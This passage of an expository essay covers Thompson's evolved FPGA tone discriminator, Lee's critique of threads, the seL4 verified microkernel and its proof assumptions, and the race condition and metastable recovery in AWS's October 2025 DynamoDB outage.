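where I₁ and I₁₀ are the summed outputs for the lower and the higher tone, and k₁ and k₂ are calibration constants. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, splicing two parents with a probability of 0.7 and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. Nothing in the score favoured separate modules or penalised feedback loops.

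The scoring method made a great difference. Earlier experiments that recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold had failed, and Thompson stresses that the score must reflect very small improvements. When the scoring constants k₁ and k₂ were both set to 1, circuits that copied the input to the output scored just well enough for the search to get stuck on them.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
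|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V for either tone |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waves |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

At generation 220, the output hovered slightly below the normal voltage for a 1, with a ripple too fast for the gates to complete a logical transition. Thompson's search was selecting logic gates for their behaviour as analogue amplifiers. The outputs for the two tones could swap between generations 1,400 and 2,800 because the score used only the size of the difference between them.

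He ended the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks spent on another project. The search had run about 250,000 tests, covering a negligible fraction of the possible strings. Gordon and Bentley attribute its success partly to drift. The population had become genetically similar long before it solved the task, and mutations then moved it through many strings with equal scores until it reached better ones.

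### Thirty-two cells and a missing explanation

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix the outputs of cells at constant values and keep each change that did not harm performance. Where the effects were too small for the program to detect, he watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. A few of these could not affect the output through any chain of connections. Fixing the ones in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely damaged the circuit's performance, although that cell did not send its computed result anywhere. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

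He and his colleague Paul Layzell then spent months analysing the circuit. They found that the unconnected cells all lay on or next to the paths of signals whose delays were critical. Changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells probably fine-tuned the timing.

The timing was harder to explain. Whenever the input went high, the gates settled within about 20 nanoseconds, and Thompson and Layzell could detect no further activity for the rest of the pulse, which lasted 50 microseconds for one tone and 500 for the other. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output was correct for its length. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this. Thompson and Layzell guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but could not confirm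 it.

Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, extends the point to artificial evolution as a whole, which can produce a system that meets its specification even though, in general, nobody understands how or why. A partial explanation can still be useful to an engineer. Thompson and Layzell judged it very unlikely that the circuit would work for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, because each high half of the wave returned the gates to the same stable state.

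Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. Gordon and Bentley go further, saying that the circuit used a fraction of the resources a human would need. The claim is plausible under Thompson's rules, but he did not compare the circuit with one designed by a human, and the tick counter shows that the comparison depends heavily on whether the human may use a clock. His account of why humans work differently is more convincing. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at once. Engineers therefore divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, which produces the near-separation that Simon described.

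### Other temperatures and other silicon

During the run the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and within that range the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When the chip was hot, the output for the higher tone, which should have been a steady 5 V, dropped to 0 V for a small fraction of the time. When it was cold, the output for the lower tone had brief pulses to 5 V. Temperature shifted the frequencies between which the circuit discriminated, because the physical properties of the components were its only measure of time. The circuit degraded more gradually than a typical digital circuit, which behaves identically up to its thermal limit and then breaks down, but it began to fail after a much smaller change in temperature.

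Thompson also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The string that had scored best lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another string came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. When he and Layzell later tried the circuit on another chip of the same type, it also performed worse. Chips with identical settings would therefore not have behaved identically, and a manufacturer would have had to test or retrain each one.

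Thompson's circuit had little of the redundancy that Buchli and Costa Santini rely on for robustness, since holding any of the 32 remaining cells at a constant value made it perform worse. Adapting to new silicon depended more on the variety in the population and the ability to continue the search than on the finished circuit.

### Testing on several chips at once

Gordon and Bentley describe a follow-up that addressed these weaknesses without imposing digital rules. Thompson listed conditions that affected the circuit, including temperature, supply voltage, differences between chips and the load on the output. He then let the final population evolve further on five chips kept at the limits of these conditions. Circuits with some robustness emerged in four of five cases. No designer had to know what a robust circuit looks like, but the method did not guarantee that the circuits would work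 under combinations of conditions that the five chips did not cover.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, repeated the two-tone task under a range of conditions and also supplied a 6-megahertz clock, which the circuits could use or ignore. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides about this experiment, give some of the details. Mutation could switch each cell between clocked and unclocked operation. Every candidate ran on four chips at once, and its overall score was the worst of the four,

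F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄),

so a circuit could not make up for failure on one chip by doing well on the others. The score also penalised outputs that kept switching during a single tone.

The resulting circuit used the clock. Gordon and Bentley report that a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, which no simulation of the first circuit had done. The search had produced a circuit that fitted the digital abstraction, although its rules did not require this. The circuit still contained many brief transient signals, and Thompson suspected that it was a digital design no human would consider. Silva and Floriano say that nobody can explain exactly why it works, but an engineer with a faithful simulation can inspect every signal in it, which was impossible with the first circuit.

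Robustness thus required a test rig with several chips under different conditions and, in this second experiment, an external clock, the component that makes the task easy for a human. It is unclear whether the robust circuits were as small as the first. The result suggests that digital constraints are more than a convenience for human designers, since artificial evolution, which does not depend on understanding the circuit, produced one that used them when portability was a selection criterion. However, this is only one circuit, and the five-chip experiment produced some robustness without reported use of a clock.

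Testing under varied conditions works best when untested cases resemble tested ones. Temperature usually changes a circuit's behaviour gradually, so success at both extremes is some evidence about the range between them. Success on some logical inputs is weaker evidence about the others. Gordon and Bentley report that Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit to multiply two three-bit numbers, using only some of the 64 possible pairs as tests. The resulting circuits could not multiply all the pairs correctly, even when the researchers drew a new sample for every generation. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A circuit with 80 inputs has 2⁸⁰ combinations, which would take about 38 billion years to test at a million per second.

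### Later evolved circuits

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a paper from Bell Labs, describes FPGA circuits evolved to switch on and off at a target frequency. Like Thompson's circuit, they depended on the particular chip, and their frequency varied from one chip to another and with temperature. They also met their target in an unintended way, by producing a harmonic, a multiple of the desired frequency, that the scoring evidently could not distinguish from it.

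Circuits evolved in simulation have the opposite problem. Gordon and Bentley describe analogue circuits by John Koza and colleagues that worked in a simulator but that nobody could build, because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Adrian Stoica and colleagues had circuits that worked on a chip but not always in simulation. They therefore tested some candidates of each generation on the chip and others in the simulator, so that designs relying on the peculiarities of either one would tend to be eliminated. Tech Briefs describes another of Stoica's projects, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in which a simulated AND gate evolved for 27 °C deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C. As with Thompson's move to new silicon, searching again repaired the circuit, producing a close approximation to an AND gate at the higher temperature.

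More recent researchers have made tolerance part of the goal from the start. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022) reports evolved circuits that compute square roots and logarithms and are robust to the failure of a component. In *Towards Smaller Single-point Failure-resilient Analog Circuits by Use of a Genetic Algorithm*, Rojec (2023) evolved arctangent circuits that tolerate the loss of any one resistor or rectifying diode. These results show that an evolved analogue circuit need not be fragile, which qualifies the lesson of 1997. However, they cover only the failures that the researchers scored, whereas noise margins protect a digital signal from any sufficiently small disturbance, whatever its cause.

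Noise margins require components that can make reliable gates in very large numbers. Ganesh points out that critics judge new devices such as memristors, resistors whose resistance depends on past current, by this standard. A chip made of memristors might do better at a task that uses their natural behaviour, as Thompson's circuit used the physics of its silicon, but its makers would then need another way to make each chip behave the same.

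## An operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof

Noise margins and a clock make a chip carry out an instruction the same way every time. A program that runs alone on such a chip is repeatable, because the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same result. A program can lose this repeatability when programmers divide it into threads, which are sequences of steps that run concurrently and share memory. The operating system switches the processor between threads, and when each switch happens depends on events outside the program, such as the arrival of data from a network.

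Each thread takes its own steps in order, but the steps of different threads can mix. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in

C(20,10) = 20!/(10!·10!) = 184,756

orders. With a third thread of ten steps, the number is 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion.

A few steps are enough to produce a wrong result. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. Each thread reads the counter, adds 1 to its copy and writes the copy back. If one thread finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. In the other 18 of the 20 possible orders, both threads read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost. A tester might still run the program thousands of times without seeing an error, because on a single processor a thread usually takes millions of steps between switches, so the two correct orders are by far the most common.

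### Lee's argument against threads

Lee (2006), in *The Problem with Threads*, traces the difficulty to a change in the mathematics. Let bₙ be the state of the machine after n steps. For a sequential program,

bₙ₊₁ = f(bₙ),

where f is the effect of the instruction that the program selects in that state. The starting state then determines everything that follows. With two threads,

bₙ₊₁ = fᵢ(bₙ), i = 1 or 2,

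and nothing in the program determines i. Programmers also lose the freedom to replace a piece of code with another that computes the same result. The replacement may pass through different intermediate states, and another thread can read or alter those states. To know whether the exchange is safe, a programmer would have to consider every other thread and every interleaving.

The usual protection is a lock, which a thread holds while it uses shared data, making other threads wait. Lee shows how hard locks are to use correctly with a short Java program that stores a value and a list of listeners, the parts of the program that are notified when the value changes. Without a lock, one thread may add a listener while another is working through the list, which will probably crash the program. If both operations take a lock, one thread can hold it while waiting for a second lock, held by a thread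 that is waiting for the first. Neither thread can ever continue, which is called deadlock. A third version copies the list while holding the lock and notifies the listeners after releasing it. This avoids both faults, but when two threads set the value at nearly the same time, the listeners may receive the changes in the wrong order and end up with the wrong value.

Lee's own group had a similar experience with Ptolemy II, a modelling program whose kernel they began writing in early 2000. In his slides, Lee describes a central piece of this code that passed a design review and a code review that year. Its tests executed every line (100 per cent code coverage), but they left untested most of the possible orders in which its threads could run. The code had been in use for four years when it deadlocked during a demonstration on 26 April 2004.

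Lee proposes building programs from deterministic parts, combining them in deterministic ways, and adding nondeterminism explicitly and only where the program needs it. In the counter example, each thread could keep its own count, and the program could add the two counts once both threads had finished. The total would then be the same whatever order the threads ran in. Lee compares the usual practice to designing an engine by starting with a pot of randomly moving molecules and constraining them until they form one.

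Lee also predicted that processors with several cores (processing units that work at the same time) would expose so many hidden faults that the next generation of computers would become nearly unusable. This was too pessimistic, because almost every phone and laptop now has such a processor. Lee accepted that threads work well in web servers, where requests are largely independent and a database manages the shared data. His argument is stronger for software that must not fail, because reviews and tests cannot cover the trillions of orders in which the threads' steps can run.

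### What the seL4 proof establishes

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can corrupt every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three faults per thousand lines and concludes that they contain thousands of faults, even if programmers have improved. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in privileged mode, such as switching between threads and passing messages, while file systems and device drivers run as ordinary programs.

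The microkernel seL4, which Heiser and his colleagues developed in Australia, was small enough for a complete proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe it as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They connected three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, and what happens when a device interrupts it, without describing how.
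- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A program generated it from a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation.
- The C code is what runs on the machine. Programmers wrote it by hand, partly for speed and partly because the software needed to run Haskell is much bigger than the kernel.

For instance, the abstract specification might require the kernel to remove a thread from the set of waiting threads. The executable specification would represent the set as a linked list and define which links to change, and the C code would change them in memory. Klein and colleagues proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that everything the lower one can do corresponds to something the upper one allows. The C code therefore follows the abstract specification.

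The individual steps of the proof use statements of the form

{P} S {Q},

which means that if condition P holds before statement S runs, condition Q holds afterwards. A simple example is {x = 5} x := x + 1 {x = 6}. About 80 per cent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concern invariants, conditions that must always hold between operations. In a list with links in both directions, if A's forward link leads to B, B's backward link must lead to A. Proving this for the code that edits the list is not enough. The verifiers also had to show that no other code in the kernel could break the list by writing to the wrong place in memory.

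People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. They finished it on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The proof covers every input and every state that the kernel can reach, whereas Miller and Thomson's evolved multipliers failed on pairs of numbers outside the test sample. No general method can determine whether any given program is correct, but programmers can write a particular program in a way that makes a proof possible.

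Klein and colleagues write that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". This conditional prediction covers how the kernel will respond to a request, but not which requests the programs running on it will make, or when. Those programs can still contain all the faults that Lee describes.

### Freedoms the designers gave up

The designers removed most of the concurrency from the kernel to make the proof feasible. Klein and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pieces of code that run in the order A, X, B. If the kernel may pause at X to let something else run, A must leave the system in a state suitable for anything that might run then, and anything that runs must leave it in a state suitable for B. The designers therefore restricted the proof to one processor and had the kernel complete most requests without pausing.

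Devices can still interrupt at any moment. The kernel could ignore interrupts until it had finished each request, but an urgent signal might then wait too long. The designers compromised by keeping interrupts disabled most of the time and allowing preemption only at a limited number of points. If an operation of a thousand instructions has three such points, the verifiers have three places to examine instead of a thousand. Running device drivers as ordinary programs removed another source of interleaving from the kernel.

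The designers also moved decisions about memory out of the kernel. When seL4 starts, it keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the rest to the first ordinary program, which distributes it. A program that wants to create a thread must supply the memory for the kernel's records from its own share. The kernel checks that each new object fits inside a free region and does not overlap another. The proof has to cover this check, but not whether the memory is distributed well. As a result, the kernel cannot run out of memory, and one program cannot starve another by making the kernel use memory up. But the program that distributes the memory can make mistakes, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that users must still trust it.

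These constraints slowed the kernel only slightly. Klein and colleagues report that its performance was comparable to that of similar kernels and that designing for proof often improved the design. The constraints mainly limited parallel work inside the kernel and the services it offers.

### What the proof assumes

In their 2009 proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. The group later removed the compiler from this list by proving that the compiled program has the same meaning as the C code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe this step, along with proofs about access control and information flow, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

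A fault fixed in 2026 showed why the remaining assumptions matter. Heiser wrote in March that verification rules out kernel crashes, subject to the proof's assumptions and the hardware. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical fault on 32-bit Arm processors that let a program with sufficient authority crash the whole system. The kernel could try to perform cache maintenance on a page that was no longer in use. Cache maintenance keeps the processor's fast temporary memory consistent with main memory. Every earlier version had the fault, including verified configurations. The proof was still valid because it had assumed correct cache maintenance.

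For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover and fixed further security faults, several of which the AI company Anthropic had reported. Because they chose to audit unproved code, the results are weak evidence about the proved code. The proof work also uncovered faults. According to the release notes for version 16.0.0, verifiers found several of the faults fixed in that release while working on a version for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less important tasks share a processor.

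The kernel also depends on the physical behaviour of the chip. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads one row of memory to flip bits in neighbouring rows. The proof does not apply to a machine on which this happens. The processor descriptions used in the proof also omit how long instructions take, so a program might infer a secret from small delays without violating any theorem. Researchers have separately calculated the longest time the kernel can take to respond. That analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing instruction times, and Heiser reports that his group has repeated it for open-source RISC-V processors.

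Nobody can prove that a specification meets its users' needs, because their expectations are informal. The verifiers have instead proved particular properties of the specification, such as that the kernel can prevent one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. However, in a keynote summarised in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warned that a system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven.

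### More than one core

The proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single core, as Lewis (2024) notes in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*. When several cores run the kernel at once, its steps can interleave, which brings back the difficulty that the original designers avoided.

The existing multicore version uses one large lock, so only one core at a time can run most of the kernel's code. At the September 2026 summit, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reported that the lock can add around 50 per cent overhead to critical operations. The alternative is a multikernel, in which each core runs an independent kernel without a shared lock. This is close to Lee's remedy, because each kernel remains sequential and most of the interaction between cores happens outside the kernels. However, a multikernel makes it harder to move threads and share resources between cores.

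An earlier attempt to verify a multicore seL4 stopped for lack of funding, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification*. Work on the multikernel is under way, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules it to finish in the third quarter of 2028, nineteen years after the single-core proof.

### The cost of proof

The original proof of seL4's correctness took 11 person-years, not counting the time spent developing reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the total for design, documentation, programming and verification at about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. The proof had 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Later extensions have brought the proofs to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that conventionally engineered high-assurance software takes at least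 as much effort and comes without such guarantees, but he adds that the effort is justified only for a highly reusable program.

Effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification, as Heiser reports from an earlier empirical study. If n is that size, dividing the system into k equal and independent modules would ideally reduce the effort from n² to

k(n/k)² = n²/k.

A specification ten times the size of seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years to verify as one piece, but 110 as ten separate modules. Heiser calls this calculation highly optimistic, since the modules together would almost certainly need a longer specification. Verifying in modules also would not help much with seL4 itself, because its functions depend heavily on one another. Simon's near-decomposability is therefore hard to achieve inside a minimal kernel.

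Software above the kernel is easier to verify. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, consists largely of components with fewer than 500 lines of code each. Because the kernel enforces the boundaries between them, verifiers can examine each one in isolation, and early trials suggest that automated tools can do much of the verification. One LionsOS network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. The code is simpler partly because a designer decides, before the system runs, which modules may interact. This fixed structure suits a machine with a stable purpose but limits how far the system can reorganise itself later.

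seL4 does not include a file system, network software or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and says that most successful deployments needed either its creators or several graduates from their university. It has nevertheless protected autonomous aircraft for years, and the carmaker NIO has used it in mass-produced electric cars since 2024.

### Proofs written with AI

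Better reuse of proofs was already reducing some of the work of verification. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Gerwin Klein reports that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13 to 90 per cent in a year. On one new platform, the existing proofs held without any work by a proof engineer.

Researchers have also begun to use seL4 to test language models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses an example from seL4 to show why existing models struggle with proofs about real software. In its system, a specially trained model proposes one proof step at a time, and a rule-based program then repairs mistakes in the proposal. A plausible but false proof does little harm because Isabelle rejects any step that does not follow.

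A much larger result came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that it had verified core code of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and AI models translated the security goals into formal specifications, which human experts reviewed in full. AI agents then wrote more than six million lines of proof in Lean, a language whose checker does the same job as Isabelle. The agents also flagged one per cent of the code for people to inspect. The work took four weeks. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved that the altered versions were insecure.

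This is strong evidence that AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, but it provides no figure to compare with seL4's 11 person-years. DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, and earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made the work faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The proofs also differ in scope, since DeepMind's concerns the security of a cryptographic library, while seL4's covers everything the kernel's C code does apart from the start-up code.

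A proof checker cannot judge the specification itself. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that users of DeepMind's work must trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code, and that the proof also makes assumptions about the low-level cryptography. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it. Writing that definition is a long but manageable task for a kernel, but for a learned system it can be unclear what the definition would contain.

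## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

A fixed structure like that of LionsOS is much harder for a cloud provider to achieve because its services depend on one another and change constantly. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, databases and other services over the internet, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began when two copies of the same program updated the same address records at an unlucky moment.

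According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 pm to 2:20 pm the next day, Pacific time. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 11 million reports about over 2,500 companies (Salina Post, 2025). Users had trouble with services including Snapchat, Netflix, the broker Robinhood and the McDonald's app. The reports give only a rough idea of the scale, because one person can file several and most people file none. The research firm Gartner, cited by CBS News, estimates that Amazon has 38 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market, which helps explain why a fault in one region affected so many companies.

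### How the address record became empty

The first service to fail was DynamoDB, a database that AWS's customers and many of its own services use. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numeric address of a load balancer. The load balancer distributes requests among many servers. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the arrangement in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, and their capacity changes so often that AWS automates nearly all updates to the address records.

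The automation has two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists them and sets each one's share of the traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plan to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

DynamoDB has several endpoints, which are names that customers can connect to. An Enactor updates them one after another. A lock on each endpoint lets only one Enactor change it at a time, and an Enactor that finds an endpoint locked tries again later. Before starting a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

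AWS describes the following sequence, with plan numbers added here for illustration:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and starts to apply it, but has unusually long delays at several endpoints.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
3. B begins deleting old plans. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. A's check is out of date by now, but A does not repeat it.
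4. B deletes plan 100 because it is fifty plans old. The main endpoint is using that plan, so all of its addresses disappear.

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all three Enactors from applying newer plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. Until then, programs that looked up the endpoint got a reply with no address. As Howard pointed out, DNS does not treat such a reply as an error.

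This was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which processes act, as with the two threads and the shared counter. The locks prevented A and B from changing an endpoint simultaneously, but they did not prevent an old plan from arriving after a new one. Howard said his team could have extended the locks across endpoints but decided against it to keep the system simple. A single lock on all endpoints would probably have kept B out while A was working, but one slow Enactor could then have delayed every update.

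Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about Howard's talk, lists five mechanisms that contributed to the failure: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the deletion of old plans, the all-or-nothing transactions and the ability to return quickly to an earlier plan. AWS had added all of them to make the system more reliable.

Engineers had designed every part, and the record could become empty without any hardware failing. AWS calls the race a latent defect. A's single check is adequate when only one Enactor is running or when every update finishes quickly, and the deletion is harmless as long as no Enactor applies an old plan. But the design lacked a requirement that covered the parts together, such as a rule that no Enactor may replace a newer plan with an older one, or that no Enactor may delete a plan in use. Either rule would have kept the record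 from becoming empty, provided the software enforced it at the moment of the change.

After the outage, AWS described this part of the system in TLA+, a mathematical language for modelling concurrent programs. Surfing Complexity reports that the original design did not contain the race, and that later incremental changes introduced it. A correct proof of the original design would therefore not have prevented the outage. To catch such a fault, engineers have to update the model with every change and check that it still matches the code. AWS used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to check the model against the code.

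### Why recovery took twelve more hours

Engineers restored the address records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but that was less than a fifth of the total duration.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The address record becomes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the systems that manage physical servers |
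| 5:28 am | These systems have regained contact with all servers |
| 6:21 am | Delays appear in sending network settings to new virtual machines |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off automatic failover in the load balancers |
| 10:36 am | Network settings arrive at normal speed again |
| 1:50 pm | The virtual-machine service has fully recovered |
| 2:20 pm | AWS's stated end of the outage |

The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server, a time-limited record that it must renew by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depended on the DynamoDB database, so the leases gradually expired during its outage. EC2 could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, but machines already running continued to work.

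When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. The work took so long that leases timed out before it was finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state, which it calls "congestive collapse". Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted the management systems, which emptied the queues.

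This created a backlog for another system, which sends network settings to new virtual machines, so some machines started without working connections. AWS's Network Load Balancer put them into service, and its health checks then failed even though the machines were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the load balancer repeatedly removed and restored capacity. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which removed still more capacity. Engineers ended this by turning off automatic failover, which let all healthy load-balancer nodes return to service.

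Ashby's point about thresholds applies here. A DynamoDB fault of a minute or two would probably have left most leases intact and hardly affected EC2. The actual fault lasted long enough to disrupt EC2 as well, although the two services had seemed nearly independent.

AWS's customer support site failed because of a different unplanned interaction. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-information system whenever that system failed to respond successfully. During the outage, the system responded, but with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and turned legitimate users away.

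### Overload that sustains itself

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an outage in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. The EC2 collapse fits this description, although AWS's summary does not use the term. The trigger ended at 2:25 am, but the management software was still stuck at 4:14 am.

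Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. It works through them in order of arrival. Callers wait one second for an answer and make up to three attempts. A three-second surge to 1,500 requests a second leaves 1,500 requests in the queue, so a new request waits 1.5 seconds. Its caller gives up and sends it again, while the first copy stays in the queue. Once every request fails in this way, the load is

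3 × 700 = 2,100 requests a second,

even though the surge is over. The queue grows by 1,100 a second. The service is working at full capacity, but all of its answers arrive too late.

With three attempts for each request, the queue can shrink only if new requests fall below about 333 a second. Between 333 and 1,000 a second, the service can either run normally or remain stuck, depending on what happened earlier, so the current rate of new requests is not enough to predict which.

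In the example, the overload continues because the service uses its capacity on requests whose callers have already given up. If it immediately rejected whatever it could not handle, it would complete up to 1,000 requests a second, more than the 700 new ones, and would catch up even with retries.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, consider this waste more fundamental than the overload. They simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step and received 30 new ones, with a retry every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one its backlog grew without limit, partly because it was reprocessing requests it had already completed. Making callers wait longer after each failure solved the problem. Keeping retries in a separate queue and serving original requests first can also solve it, without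 the added delay.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to parts that each act to restore stability but disturb one another. They argue that defining the problem as overload is too narrow, and describe a gaming company where the number of active servers kept rising and falling instead. Brooker (2021) argues that Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their idea, since problems of this kind were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

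Metastable failures are uncommon in public records but tend to be long. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 published incident reports and found 21 cases, most commonly lasting between four and ten hours, according to Huang's (2022) slides on the study. Retries helped to sustain over half of them. Retry storms can also be much shorter. In a test described in *RetryGuard* (2025), DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise because a service that ran short programs on demand scaled up faster than the database did.

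Bronson and colleagues write that these failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing theory, simulations and imitation services to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. These predictions are useful even though they cannot give the date of the next trigger. Avoiding the vulnerable conditions altogether is expensive. In the example, the company would need capacity for more than 2,100 requests a second to serve 700. Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, says that avoiding these conditions is sometimes impossible.

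### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will inevitably have serious accidents. His theory, which he developed after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, depends on two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone has time to stop it. Perrow added that redundant safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

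Much of the outage fits this account. The race condition needed at least two Enactors, and AWS ran three for safety. New connections to DynamoDB failed as soon as the record was empty, but engineers took 50 minutes to identify the source. According to Surfing Complexity, they spent 15 minutes going through alerts to find the one that showed the underlying problem.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found technical expertise, constant attention to small problems and a readiness to let front-line workers decide in a crisis, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may abort a landing.

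Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation and airliners have a very low accident rate. He classed whole industries together, although engineers can choose how tightly to couple a particular design. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart. Coupling also varied within AWS, since DynamoDB's customers immediately became unable to open new connections while virtual machines that were already running stayed up.

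They object that the high-reliability research studied unusual organisations, with stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. An aborted carrier landing is nearly always safe, so a sailor can call one off without knowing what is happening elsewhere. AWS's engineers rarely had an option that safe. For example, turning off automatic failover returned healthy capacity to service, but it also removed a protection against real failures. AWS's technology was also not stable, because the race condition came from later changes to the design.

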